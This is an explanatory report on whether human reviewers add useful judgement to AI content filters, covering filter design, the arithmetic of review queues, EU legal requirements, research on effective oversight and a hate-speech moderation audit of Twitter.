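# Human review of AI-filtered content: whether people supply the judgement that filters lack, and what keeps them attentive

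## What content filters do and what the human reviewer is asked to add

A content filter is software that scores or labels a post, a prompt or an AI system's output against a rule, and may then block the item or pass it on. Social media platforms run filters on what people post. Companies that offer chatbots and image generators run them on users' requests and on generated content, which is the text, images, audio, video or code that an AI system produces. Every filter blocks some harmless items and lets some harmful ones through. A common remedy is to add a human reviewer, called a moderator on social media platforms, who must or can make a decision before or after the software acts. Engineers call this arrangement human-in-the-loop.

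Human review works only if the reviewer correctly judges the items that the filter gets wrong and still examines items properly after hours in which nearly all of them were harmless. These two conditions need to be tested separately, because a reviewer can meet one without meeting the other.

### How a filter reaches a verdict

The simplest filters match new items against known ones. An operator keeps a database of forbidden material and stores a short digital fingerprint, or hash, for each file. The software then computes the fingerprint of every upload and looks for an identical or similar one in the database. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), give the example of YouTube's ContentID, which searches uploads for copies of files that copyright holders have supplied. Matching is fast,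 but it cannot catch material that nobody has entered in the database, and one wrong entry causes the same error on every copy. Cruder filters block anything that contains a forbidden word. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, recalls that the image generator Midjourney, to prevent sexualised images, used to refuse any prompt that contained the word "cervix", which would have included requests for medical illustrations.

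A trained classifier can handle items that nobody has seen before. People first label many examples as breaking the rule or not, and training adjusts the model until its scores separate the two groups. The model then gives each new item a score, usually between 0 and 1. The score measures how closely the item resembles those that labellers marked as violations, so it reflects their mistakes as well as their good judgement.

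The newest kind of filter is a general language model that is given the written policy and the item, and returns a label, often with a reason. Meta and others have been moving moderation work to such models. The operator can change a rule by editing the policy text instead of collecting thousands of new labels. The reason can help a reviewer, but it is also generated text and may not describe how the model chose the label.

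Someone also has to choose the score above which a classifier flags an item. A lower threshold misses fewer violations but wrongly flags more items. In an invented example, a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 100 break a rule. The prevalence, the share of all items that break the rule, is 1 per cent. At a threshold of 0.9, the filter flags 60 posts, of which 54 are violations. Precision, the share of flagged items that break the rule, is 54/60, or 90 per cent. Recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the filter flags, is 54/100, or 54 per cent. To miss fewer violations, the operator lowers the threshold to 0.5. The filter now flags 300 posts, of which 90 are violations, so recall rises to 90 per cent and precision falls to 30 per cent.

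In that longer queue, seven in every ten posts are harmless, and the reviewer never sees the ten violations that the filter missed. Precision depends on how common violations are as well as on the threshold. If only 10 of the 10,000 posts broke the rule, a filter with the same error rates would flag 9 of them along with about 212 harmless posts, and precision would drop to roughly 4 per cent. This is normal for rare and serious harms, where an operator who insists on high recall gives the reviewer a queue of almost entirely harmless posts.

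### Where the reviewer can stand

The errors a reviewer can catch depend on where in the process the review happens. Some reviewers approve output before anyone else sees it. IT Brew's *What makes a good human in the loop?* describes a cloud consultancy, Innovative Solutions, where an AI tool drafts the document that sets out what a customer will get, and a salesperson who knows the job must approve the draft. This catches errors before they do damage, but a person has to spend time on every item.

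Platforms cannot afford to have people review every post, so their moderators mostly work through a queue of flagged items. The filter's scores determine which items reach a moderator and in what order, a practice known as triage. These moderators can undo false alarms but do not see what the filter passed. Reviewers who hear appeals see even less, because they get only the decisions that someone contested.

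People can also review a sample of past decisions. If the sample includes items that the filter let through, the operator can estimate recall, which is impossible from a queue of flagged items alone. This review comes too late to help most of the individuals affected. Finally, people write the rules and label the training examples. They are the least involved with individual posts, but a change they make affects every later post.

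Griffin and Stallman would shift effort from individual complaints towards sampling, with policy experts examining statistically representative sets of decisions and feeding corrections back into the filter. This is partly because of scale. According to figures they cite, YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. At ten seconds a comment and 480 working hours per person in a quarter, checking the removed comments alone would occupy about 6,700 people full time. At two minutes a comment, it would take about 80,000. A very large company could perhaps pay for the ten-second check, but it is much harder to see one paying for the longer examination that people usually have in mind when they ask for human review.

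Reviewing generated content differs from reviewing posts in the judgement and attention it requires. A post has an author, and often the moderator only has to judge what that author meant and who will read it. Generated content has a user who requested it and a model that composed it, so the reviewer has to weigh the user's likely purpose and, separately, whether the output is fit to release. Many of the faults in generated drafts break no content rule. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position* quotes Ali Etemad, a computer engineer, who describes asking language models for references and receiving plausible papers that do not exist. A reviewer has to look up the references to catch this error, because even a careful reading of the draft will not reveal it.

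The timing of review also differs. A moderator usually reviews a post that already exists and may already have an audience. A chatbot writes its answer within seconds, in a private conversation, and having a person approve each reply would make the service unworkable. Control therefore depends mostly on the software. As Gahntz sets out, developers can build restrictions into the model, add a filter to it, or limit by contract what users may do. People examine flagged conversations afterwards or train the model beforehand. They still approve output before release when it is a draft that someone intends to publish, send or sign.

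### The case for a watchful person

The argument for human review starts with the fact that a filter applies a rule, or a pattern learned from past applications of the rule, without understanding the rule's purpose. The same footage and slogans can appear in a news report about a terrorist group and in that group's recruitment video. Someone who knows why the rule exists can tell the two apart, and can also notice when the rule itself gives a bad result. Shawn Spooner of the advertising company Billups gives IT Brew a more everyday example, a tool that places billboard designs in simulated surroundings. If it put Nike's advertisement in a setting unrelated to sport, his staff would immediately see a mistake that the tool had missed.

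The second half of the argument concerns responsibility. In the Queen's University article, keeping a person in the loop is a moral decision, because a system cannot answer for what it does. Someone is still responsible for a delegated decision, but it is harder to tell who. A biased result is also harder to challenge when it comes from a procedure than when a named person has to explain it. Benjamin Kwan, a neuroradiologist who studies language models in medical training, wants a "professor-in-the-loop" for any decision about a trainee. On this view, the reviewer not only corrects the system's errors but also directs it and takes responsibility for the result.

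The case for human review is serious and doesn't depend on filters being bad, but it is stronger against some filters than others. A hash match takes no account of context. A language model given the full policy and the surrounding conversation can often separate reporting from propaganda. Whether that counts as understanding matters less here than whether a reviewer does better on the same items. The responsibility argument holds even for a very accurate filter, but while it supports naming someone who answers for the system, it doesn't by itself justify having that person look at each item.

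Much of the proposal's appeal also comes from treating presence, attention, judgement and the power to act as the same thing. Suppose a filter has flagged a news report as terrorist propaganda and sent it to a moderator. She is present if the workflow cannot continue until she clicks. She is attentive if she opens the report and examines it before clicking. Judgement means deciding how a rule applies to a particular item given its context, intent and likely harm. She exercises it when she recognises the report as journalism and sees why the rule should exempt it. She has the power to act if her decision restores the report and her quota gives her time to decide without penalty. Each of these can fail while the others hold. A tired expert may not pay attention, a careful newcomer may lack judgement, and an attentive expert cannot act on her judgement if the interface offers only "confirm".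 Researchers who have set out conditions for effective oversight make roughly similar distinctions.

When all four hold, the result is attentive oversight, in which the reviewer examines the item, can detect an error and can act on it. In nominal oversight, a person is present and approves, but rarely examines or changes anything. The two can look identical from outside because both leave a record of human approval. Advocates of human review recognise this danger. The Queen's University article warns of oversight that is "symbolic rather than active", and Aron Lindberg, who teaches information systems at the Stevens Institute of Technology, tells IT Brew that a person placed at the end of a highly automated process can feel a bit "pro forma". He wants reviewers to have tools for inspecting how the system produced its result, so he is asking for judgement and power more than presence.

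Two well-known effects in particular threaten reviewers' attention. The vigilance decrement is the decline, with time on task, in how well people detect rare events. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated verdict instead of examining the item oneself. They are easy to confuse because both end with reviewers approving items they should have stopped. The vigilance decrement develops over a long session in which little happens, even without a filter, while automation bias requires an automated verdict and can appear on the first item of the day.

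### What European law requires

Two European Union laws require parts of the proposal. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, gives users the right to complain about moderation decisions, including decisions to leave a reported post up. Article 20(6), as quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires platforms to put decisions on these complaints under the "supervision" of suitably qualified people, and forbids them to leave the decisions to software alone. This requirement applies only to complaints, so the filter's original decision may be fully automated.

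It is less clear whether a person must look at each complaint. Griffin and Stallman think this is not required, because "supervision" can mean a higher-level role and recital 58 applies the phrase "subject to human review" to complaint-handling systems rather than to complaints. They also think this reading would work better in practice, since giving overworked moderators more to review would lead to more rubber-stamping. Theirs is a scholarly interpretation, not a court's, and the text also offers support for a stricter reading. The decisions that need supervision are the reasoned decisions that paragraph 5 requires the platform to send to each complainant, which suggests that a qualified person has some role in each one. On either reading, the article requires qualified staff and something more than automation, but it does not specify how closely anyone must look.

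The AI Act covers the reviewer's situation in more detail. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop a high-risk AI system or have it developed, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, decide against using the system, and halt it with a stop button or similar procedure. Under paragraph 4(b), they must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency people may have to trust the system's output automatically or too much.

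The AI Act is fairly concrete about judgement and the power to act, but it covers attention only as awareness of automation bias, and people who know about a bias can still be subject to it. The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* also finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, the employer, not the company that built the filter, sets a moderator's quota.

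Article 14 covers high-risk systems, and most content filters are not obviously among them. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or if its intended purpose appears in Annex III. Annex III, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page, covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice, but does not list content moderation as a use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, describe the list as exhaustive unless the Commission amends it by delegated act. They add that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so a provider cannot escape the high-risk category just by adding a reviewer. Annex III does include systems that monitor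 and evaluate workers' performance, so software that scores moderators could fall under Article 14 even if the filter whose output they check does not.

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet, either. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The duties apply to systems already on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

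From 2 December 2026, the same amending law bans placing AI systems on the market if they are intended to produce sexual abuse material involving children or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. The ban also applies when such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus gives examples of safeguards: refusal training, guardrails on prompts, content classification and filtering, abuse detection, and procedures for acting on reports. Human review of outputs is not among the examples.

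## Theory: when a reviewer can correct a filter

A reviewer can improve on a filter's verdict only if she has information that the filter did not receive, or makes better use of the same information. If the filter misjudged a reply because it didn't receive the surrounding conversation, the operator can supply the conversation, which costs far less than paying a reviewer. If the filter had the whole conversation and still got the reply wrong, the operator has a reason to hire someone. The operator can find out which case applies by giving the filter and a reviewer the same material and comparing their decisions.

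### Which parts of judgement need a person

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. A man who sends his neighbour a slur uses the word, and the neighbour who writes a post about the message mentions it. A word filter blocks both. The surrounding text, such as the previous sentence or the post being answered, is usually enough to tell them apart, and a language model that receives this text can often do so. Sometimes the evidence lies outside the post, as when news organisations and terrorist groups post the same footage, and a reviewer who sees only the clip has no advantage over the filter.

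Irony and intent are harder to judge, for people as well as for software. According to *Inside content moderation* (2025), from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, the cases left for human moderators are often the most complex and distressing, and large platforms frequently outsource them to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. HIIG also describes a gesture that expresses approval in the United States but is offensive in Brazil. A moderator in Nairobi may be no better than the filter at interpreting that gesture, so a reviewer of Brazilian posts needs to know Brazil. Even people with the right background disagree. Meta's automated systems flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times as possible incitement, and two human reviewers then reached opposite conclusions. Policy specialists decided that it broke no rule, and the Oversight Board, which rules on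 contested moderation decisions at Meta, upheld their decision after consulting experts and its own past decisions. Reviewers working through a queue could not do that much research for each post. And if an author's intention left no trace in the post or its surroundings, more context or a better reviewer will not reveal it.

Most content rules have exceptions, for news, education or art. An operator can write the foreseeable ones into the policy given to a language model. Posts are difficult when two legitimate considerations conflict and nobody has ranked them, as with footage that documents an atrocity but also humiliates the victim. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes the same conflict in courts and welfare offices, where officials must follow rules to treat everyone alike but also use discretion to respond to individual circumstances.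 More of one means less of the other. Green concludes that the more discretion a decision needs, the less suitable it is for an algorithm, because algorithms follow predetermined rules.

That reasoning applies better to a risk score than to a language model, which can weigh considerations that nobody put into a formula. The stronger reason for a person to decide is now that someone with recognised authority should settle a conflict between values. But when reviewers have discretion, two conscientious reviewers may settle the same conflict differently, and the people whose posts they judge will see that as arbitrary.

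A reviewer can notice that a rule fits badly only by judging it against some other standard. Midjourney's filter, for example, made no error by its own standard when it blocked the word "cervix". A language model might be good at pointing out cases where a policy gives an odd result, but this helps only if someone can change the policy. A frontline moderator often can't. She also sees one post at a time, while the problem with a rule may be visible only across hundreds of posts, and if her employer scores her decisions against that rule, she has a reason to keep quiet. Judging the rules still needs people, but they are better placed in a policy team than in the review queue.

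Software cannot be held responsible for a result, however much context it has. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two conditions for attributing responsibility to a human. The system's behaviour must respond to human reasons ("tracking"), and it must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it ("tracing"). Recording a person's name in an approval log meets neither condition. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that people in this position sense this. Participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crash felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had a choice. The experiment measured perceptions, which may differ from actual responsibility, but it gives little reason to expect that people will feel answerable for a result just because they were assigned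 to oversee it.

### What the reviewer needs

Apart from responsibility, the human advantage depends on who the reviewer is and what she can see and change. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define effective oversight in these terms in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person is effective at it if and only if she meets four conditions.

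The first is causal power, the ability to sufficiently affect the relevant part of the world, such as a moderator's ability to restore a post. Sterz and colleagues contrast this with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's decisions by default.

Epistemic access means that the overseer knows what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what each intervention would lead to. This may require social or cultural knowledge, as with the Brazilian gesture. Her knowledge can have gaps as long as she knows enough to reduce the risk.

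Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through, which includes the ability to stay attentive. If overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, the overseer lacks self-control in this sense, however willing she is. Under this definition, inattention in such a job is a fault in the job, so a platform could not fix it by telling moderators to concentrate.

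An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk and gives suitable weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides high rankings for applicants of colour. He has causal power, knowledge and self-control, but he makes the system worse. A more ordinary example is a moderator whose pay depends on speed. She may start the job with good intentions but learn to put clearing the queue ahead of judging each item carefully.

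Sterz and colleagues adopt an account on which moral responsibility consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control. They therefore equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, a moderator who cannot restore a post, or cannot know that the filter was wrong, is neither effective nor morally responsible for the error.

The definition has limits because it comes from conceptual analysis and uses words such as "sufficient" and "fitting", which leave open how much knowledge or power is enough. Sterz and colleagues intend this vagueness, since overseeing a factory robot requires different things from overseeing an admissions tool, but a platform cannot use the definition to work out how many seconds a reviewer should spend on a post. To make it more practical, they list 16 factors that usually help or hinder an overseer, and they describe the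 list as incomplete.

| Group | Usually helps | Usually hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Technical design | Options to intervene; a system the overseer can adapt; a system she can understand; readable inputs and outputs; preselection of outputs to review | |
| The individual | Training; domain expertise; conscientiousness; motivation | Exhaustion; automation bias |
| The environment | Adequate job design; independent thinking; accountability | Role conflicts; time pressure; accountability, in some cases |

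Accountability can help or hinder a reviewer. A moderator who must explain her decisions may examine posts more carefully, but if she has to file a report only when she overrides the filter, she may leave a wrong verdict alone. She also judges less independently when she sees the filter's score first, since people then tend to notice evidence that agrees with it. One remedy, which researchers have tested in experiments, is to withhold the score until she has reached her own view. Automation bias is hardest to prevent when the filter is good, because turning to other tasks is then a rational use of time, and a long run without bad consequences can produce what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

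Several of these factors depend more on employment than on software. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the four conditions to research on work design. People who identify with the role are more likely to see their contribution as meaningful. A satisfying job also makes fitting intentions more likely, although no design can prevent someone from acting in bad faith.

On content moderation, *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) reviews research from several disciplines and identifies 14 factors that influence meaningful human involvement in automated and semi-automated decisions. It treats human expertise as indispensable in designing and training moderation systems as well as in deciding cases. It also finds that disciplines define human-in-the-loop differently and that researchers still do not understand well enough what determines the quality of decisions that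 people and software make together. Merely requiring a human in the process does very little to solve these problems. *Better Together* (Stenzel and Kettemann, 2026) similarly argues that the Digital Services Act fails to recognise how people and software produce moderation decisions together, and proposes a code of conduct for that interaction.

### Why two layers do not multiply their reliability

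Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions can correct only the posts that reach her. In an invented example, a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 3,000 break a rule. The filter flags 80 per cent of the violations (2,400) and 5 per cent of the harmless posts (49,850). The queue holds 52,250 posts, of which 4.6 per cent are violations. The reviewer, who represents a whole team, recognises 90 per cent of the violations in the queue and wrongly removes 5 per cent of the harmless posts in it. At 20 seconds a post, the work takes about 290 hours.

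| Arrangement | Violations stopped | Harmless posts removed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter removes everything it flags | 2,400 (80%) | 49,850 | 0 |
| The reviewer decides on flagged posts and catches 90% | 2,160 (72%) | about 2,490 | about 290 |
| The same, but she catches 70% | 1,680 (56%) | about 2,490 | about 290 |
| Filter and reviewer both check every post, either can remove it, and their errors are independent | 2,940 (98%) | about 97,200 | about 5,560 |

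Adding the reviewer lowers the number of violations stopped from 2,400 to 2,160, because she can release flagged posts but cannot find unflagged ones. The 600 violations that the filter missed stay online however good she is. Her contribution is to release more than 47,000 harmless posts, a large benefit to the people who wrote them. Even so, slightly more than half of the posts she removes are harmless, because her 5 per cent error rate applies to so many harmless posts. If tiredness reduces her catch rate to 70 per cent, the platform stops only 56 per cent of all violations.

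People who call human review a second line of defence often have a different calculation in mind. If the filter misses 20 per cent of violations and the reviewer misses 10 per cent, it seems that both should miss only 2 per cent, or 60 posts. The correct formula for the share that gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the filter missed)

The second term equals 10 per cent only if the reviewer examines every post and her errors are independent of the filter's. If she reviews only the queue of flagged posts, it is 100 per cent, because she never sees the violations the filter missed, and 20 per cent of violations get past both. She also mistakenly releases a tenth of the 80 per cent that were flagged, or another 8 per cent, so 28 per cent of violations get through in total.

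Showing her every post would remove the selection problem but take about 19 times as many hours, and the errors would still tend to coincide, because some posts are difficult for everyone. Suppose half the violations are plain and half are veiled. The filter misses 5 per cent of the plain ones and 35 per cent of the veiled ones, an average of 20. The reviewer misses 2 per cent and 18 per cent, an average of 10. Even if nothing else links their errors, both miss 0.1 per cent of the plain violations and 6.3 per cent of the veiled ones, or 3.2 per cent overall. That is 96 posts, instead of the 60 given by multiplying the two averages. She misses 16 per cent of the violations that the filter missed. In general, the joint miss rate is the product of the two averages plus the covariance of the two miss rates, which measures how far the same posts are difficult for both.

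Two other things can raise the covariance. If the same team labels a classifier's training examples and reviews its results, the team and the classifier may share blind spots. The classifier's verdict can also sway the reviewer. If a "no violation" label led her to miss 40 per cent of the violations that carried it, she and the classifier would both miss 240 posts. In a queue of flagged posts, the flag encourages her to remove a post, but finding about 21 harmless posts for every violation encourages her to release it.

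The covariance can also be negative, and this is the best theoretical argument for human review. If the reviewer missed 18 per cent of the plain violations and only 2 per cent of the veiled ones, her average miss rate would still be 10 per cent, but 0.8 per cent of violations, or 24 posts, would get past both her and the filter. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use the word synergy for the most demanding form of effective oversight, in which a person and an AI system together can outperform either alone. A reviewer's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to her value to a platform, because a mediocre reviewer who understands coded slang may add more than an excellent one whose strengths duplicate the filter's.

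Reviewers' time is a further limit, which *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the time each one needs and C the time available. The queue in the example needs 290 hours of review. With only 145, the team must skip half the posts or give each one ten seconds, and either way it will probably catch fewer violations. The loss is also hard to detect. If the catch rate falls from 90 to 70 per cent, violations released from the queue rise from 240 to 720, but the platform records only a fall in removals of violations from 2,160 to 1,680, which could be mistaken for an improvement in users' behaviour.

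Hiring more reviewers gives only temporary relief if the load keeps growing at a compound rate. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling an otherwise fixed capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years. Naito designed the model for patent examination, court filings and peer review, and has not calibrated it against data. But a platform open to everyone has the same problem, because the volume of posts does not depend on the number of reviewers.

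Reviewers can learn about the 600 missed violations by sampling unflagged posts, but this takes more care than reviewing the queue. Only about one unflagged post in 1,580 breaks the rule, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about six violations and take 56 hours to review at 20 seconds a post. A reviewer who wrongly condemns 5 per cent of harmless posts would also report about 500 of those as violations. Nobody could estimate the filter's recall from that result, which strengthens the argument in Verfassungsblog for giving samples to policy experts. The experts would need more time for each post and probably a second opinion on every apparent violation.

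### Whether requiring a human can make matters worse

Green argues that a weak safeguard can do more harm than none, because people rely on it. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on the use of algorithms by governments. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, others require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human oversight. The policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, but most of the research he reviews suggests that they cannot do it reliably. As a result, he argues, the presence of a human makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors to its operator.

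*State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates how oversight can legitimise a doubtful tool. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. He thinks the court should have resolved its doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness before letting judges see the score, instead of relying on their discretion.

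Green illustrates the transfer of blame with a case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false match by a facial recognition system. The three companies behind the system blamed the operators. The police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the people who chose and supplied the system more responsible. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise argues that failures in such arrangements are often outside the human's control, and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat.

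Sterz and colleagues reply that it is too early to dismiss oversight when few people have said what would make it effective. They call the evidence mixed and cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors. Green himself mentions one, an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many erroneous scores. The four conditions also address part of his complaint about blame, since an operator without causal power or epistemic access is not morally responsible for the outcome. But this shows only that the blame is undeserved, and an employer with an approval log can still discipline the person named in it.

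Another reply is that Green defines oversight narrowly, as human judgement at the moment when an algorithm makes a particular decision. Gaube and colleagues add two layers to these real-time checks. In systemic oversight, people review aggregate results and use them to retrain or redesign the system, and in compliance oversight, they enforce legal and contractual duties. Under this wider definition, people can deal with the 600 missed posts even if no moderator sees them in a queue. Gaube and colleagues still share one of Green's main worries, that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are held responsible but cannot prevent harm.

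Legal scholars have reached a similar position. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that policymakers should regulate the whole system of people and software instead of carelessly placing a human in it. They warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers try to fix an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The queue calculation illustrates their point, because the human strengths on such lists have no effect on posts that the workflow never sends to a human.

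Green doubts that better training and interfaces would fully solve the problem. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. This objection is weaker for content moderation, where platforms use filters largely because nobody could read everything. A moderator may well judge a particular post better than the filter does, and her difficulty is more likely to be the number of posts. Green's other objection, that even perfect oversight cannot justify a system whose purpose is wrong, does apply to moderation. Careful reviewers would not justify a filter that enforced an unjust rule, and would only make the filter harder to criticise.

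His alternative is institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to justify in writing why it is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not proceed without approval. Large platforms would find it hard to adopt the whole proposal, because switching off an inadequate filter would leave most posts unchecked or delayed. A platform that relies on its moderators could more easily provide the evidence, by publishing how often they catch known violations and how many harmless posts they remove, along with an estimate of what the filter misses.

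Green also proposes dividing work between people and algorithms according to how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm can make most of the decisions that need little discretion, but people should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. Copies of a file that specialists have identified as illegal would then need little human attention, while satire in a language that the classifier handles badly would go straight to someone who speaks it. Ordering a queue only by the classifier's score cannot separate these cases, since a post can get a low score because the classifier handles that kind of post badly.

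## Audits and comparisons of filters and human reviewers

A fair comparison would give a filter and a reviewer the same posts and check both against a trustworthy answer. Outsiders can rarely run one, because the platforms hold the posts, the filters' scores and the records of who made each decision. The best public evidence comes from researchers who had a very large sample of tweets labelled and tested filters against the labels. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has also tested language models against its own reviewers and released some results, but with little detail.

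### A day on Twitter

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, audited Twitter as it was in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought it. They drew 540,000 tweets from all 375 million public tweets and retweets of a single day, captured about ten minutes after posting. The sample covered eight languages and, as a secondary check, four countries where English dominates. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. A tweet was hateful, following Twitter's rule at the time, if it promoted violence against or directly attacked a group defined by characteristics such as race, religion or gender. Abuse aimed at anyone else counted as offensive, which the hate speech rule did not prohibit.

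On average across the languages, 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful, or about 225,000 a day. Five months later, 20.4 per cent of the hateful tweets had gone. This figure overstates what Twitter did, because the data do not distinguish tweets that Twitter deleted from those their authors deleted. Account suspensions, which only Twitter can impose, removed 8.6 per cent of the hateful tweets.

Twitter had suspended 8.4 per cent of the users who posted hate speech and 8.2 per cent of those who did not. After allowing for other features of the tweets and their authors, the researchers found that scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content 17 points more likely. For hate speech, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Calls for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hate speech, although the main sample included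 only 60 of them.

Difficult cases do not seem to explain this. Of the tweets that all three annotators had labelled hateful, 20.4 per cent were gone, compared with 21.3 per cent of those that only one annotator had labelled hateful. If Twitter had been removing the obvious cases and leaving up the less clear ones, the first figure should have been much higher.

The audit measures the combined result of software and human review, so it cannot show how much each was responsible for the failures. A hateful tweet may have stayed online because no filter flagged it, because it was flagged but never reviewed, or because a moderator approved it. The low removal rate is strong evidence that Twitter's enforcement was weak, but it shows little about how well moderators judged the tweets they saw.

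### The mistakes filters made

The researchers also used the labels to test filters. For each language, they tested up to five of the most downloaded open-source hate speech classifiers, along with Perspective API (a widely used commercial service) and GPT-5.1 (a much later language model from OpenAI).

No threshold gave any classifier both high precision and high recall. Average precision, a common summary of this trade-off, averages precision over different levels of recall. It equals 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly the prevalence for a random one. Perspective API did best in all eight languages, but its average precision ranged from 0.31 in French, about 50 times the score of a random ranking, down to 0.02 in Turkish, only about four times the random score. It reached only 0.11 in English, although English has more resources for training classifiers than most languages. GPT-5.1 had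 high recall but flagged so many harmless tweets that its precision was very low.

The researchers read the non-hateful tweets among the top 0.5 per cent of scores to find out what had misled the classifiers. Offensive tweets made up 38 per cent of that top group on average. Someone swearing at a referee may use much the same words as someone swearing at an ethnic minority, but only the second breaks the rule. Most of the other errors involved tweets that quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it, or whose meaning depended on context or spelling.

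People make some of these errors of judgement too. Lee and colleagues (2024), whom Tonneau and colleagues cite, reported that both human moderators and software silence posts in which people describe racist abuse they have received, and that reframing the guidelines may help. A reviewer who follows a badly worded rule can therefore repeat the filter's mistake.

The result for GPT-5.1 also needs caution. The model classified each tweet without the surrounding conversation, although 57 per cent of the tweets in the main sample were replies. Its instructions excluded merely offensive posts from hate speech but included "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, which looks broader than the annotators' rule. Some of its false alarms may therefore come from the instructions, which a platform would normally test and revise before use.

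More fundamentally, the study treated the annotators' labels as the correct answers, so a filter was marked wrong whenever it disagreed with them, even if it was right. The study shows that filters often disagree with trained people who had time to read each tweet, but it does not establish that a moderator with a queue to clear would do better.

### How far people agree

The annotators often disagreed with one another. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

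κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Across all the samples, kappa for the choice between hateful, offensive and neutral was 0.50, and in individual languages it ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. Raw percentage agreement would have been much higher, because people easily agree about most harmless tweets. When annotators labelled scams, for example, their raw agreement exceeded 97 per cent, but kappa averaged only 0.25 across languages.

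The counts behind the removal rates show more directly what one person catches. Tonneau and colleagues report how many of three annotators labelled each of 423 hateful tweets as hateful. All three did so for 103 tweets, two for 151 and only one for 169, so the average annotator recognised about 61 per cent of the 423. Discussion among the annotators, or a check by the study's first author, settled the cases that lacked a majority.

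It is unclear from these counts whether the other annotators read a tweet and judged it differently or read past it. The researchers tried to keep annotators attentive by hiding four test items with known answers in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sending the whole batch back if an annotator missed any of them. Two of the four were hateful, while an average batch would contain about seven real hateful tweets. This check would catch someone who had stopped reading, but not someone whose attention lapsed now and then.

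The later checking was also uneven, since the first author re-examined every tweet that at least one annotator had labelled as hateful, but not the hundreds of thousands that nobody had. If all three annotators missed a hateful tweet, it entered the data as harmless, and a filter that flagged it was counted as raising a false alarm. Because hateful tweets were so rare, even a few of these mistakes could noticeably lower a filter's measured precision.

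Human judgement can still be useful when moderators disagree, since several people who discuss a case may reach a better decision than one of them alone. But few platforms could afford a panel for every post. Venire, a tool that researchers built for Reddit moderators, is meant to reserve panels for the posts that need them. It uses a model trained on past decisions to predict where moderators would disagree, and sends those cases to several people. Without such a tool, one moderator usually decides each case and the disagreement stays hidden, though users still notice inconsistent decisions.

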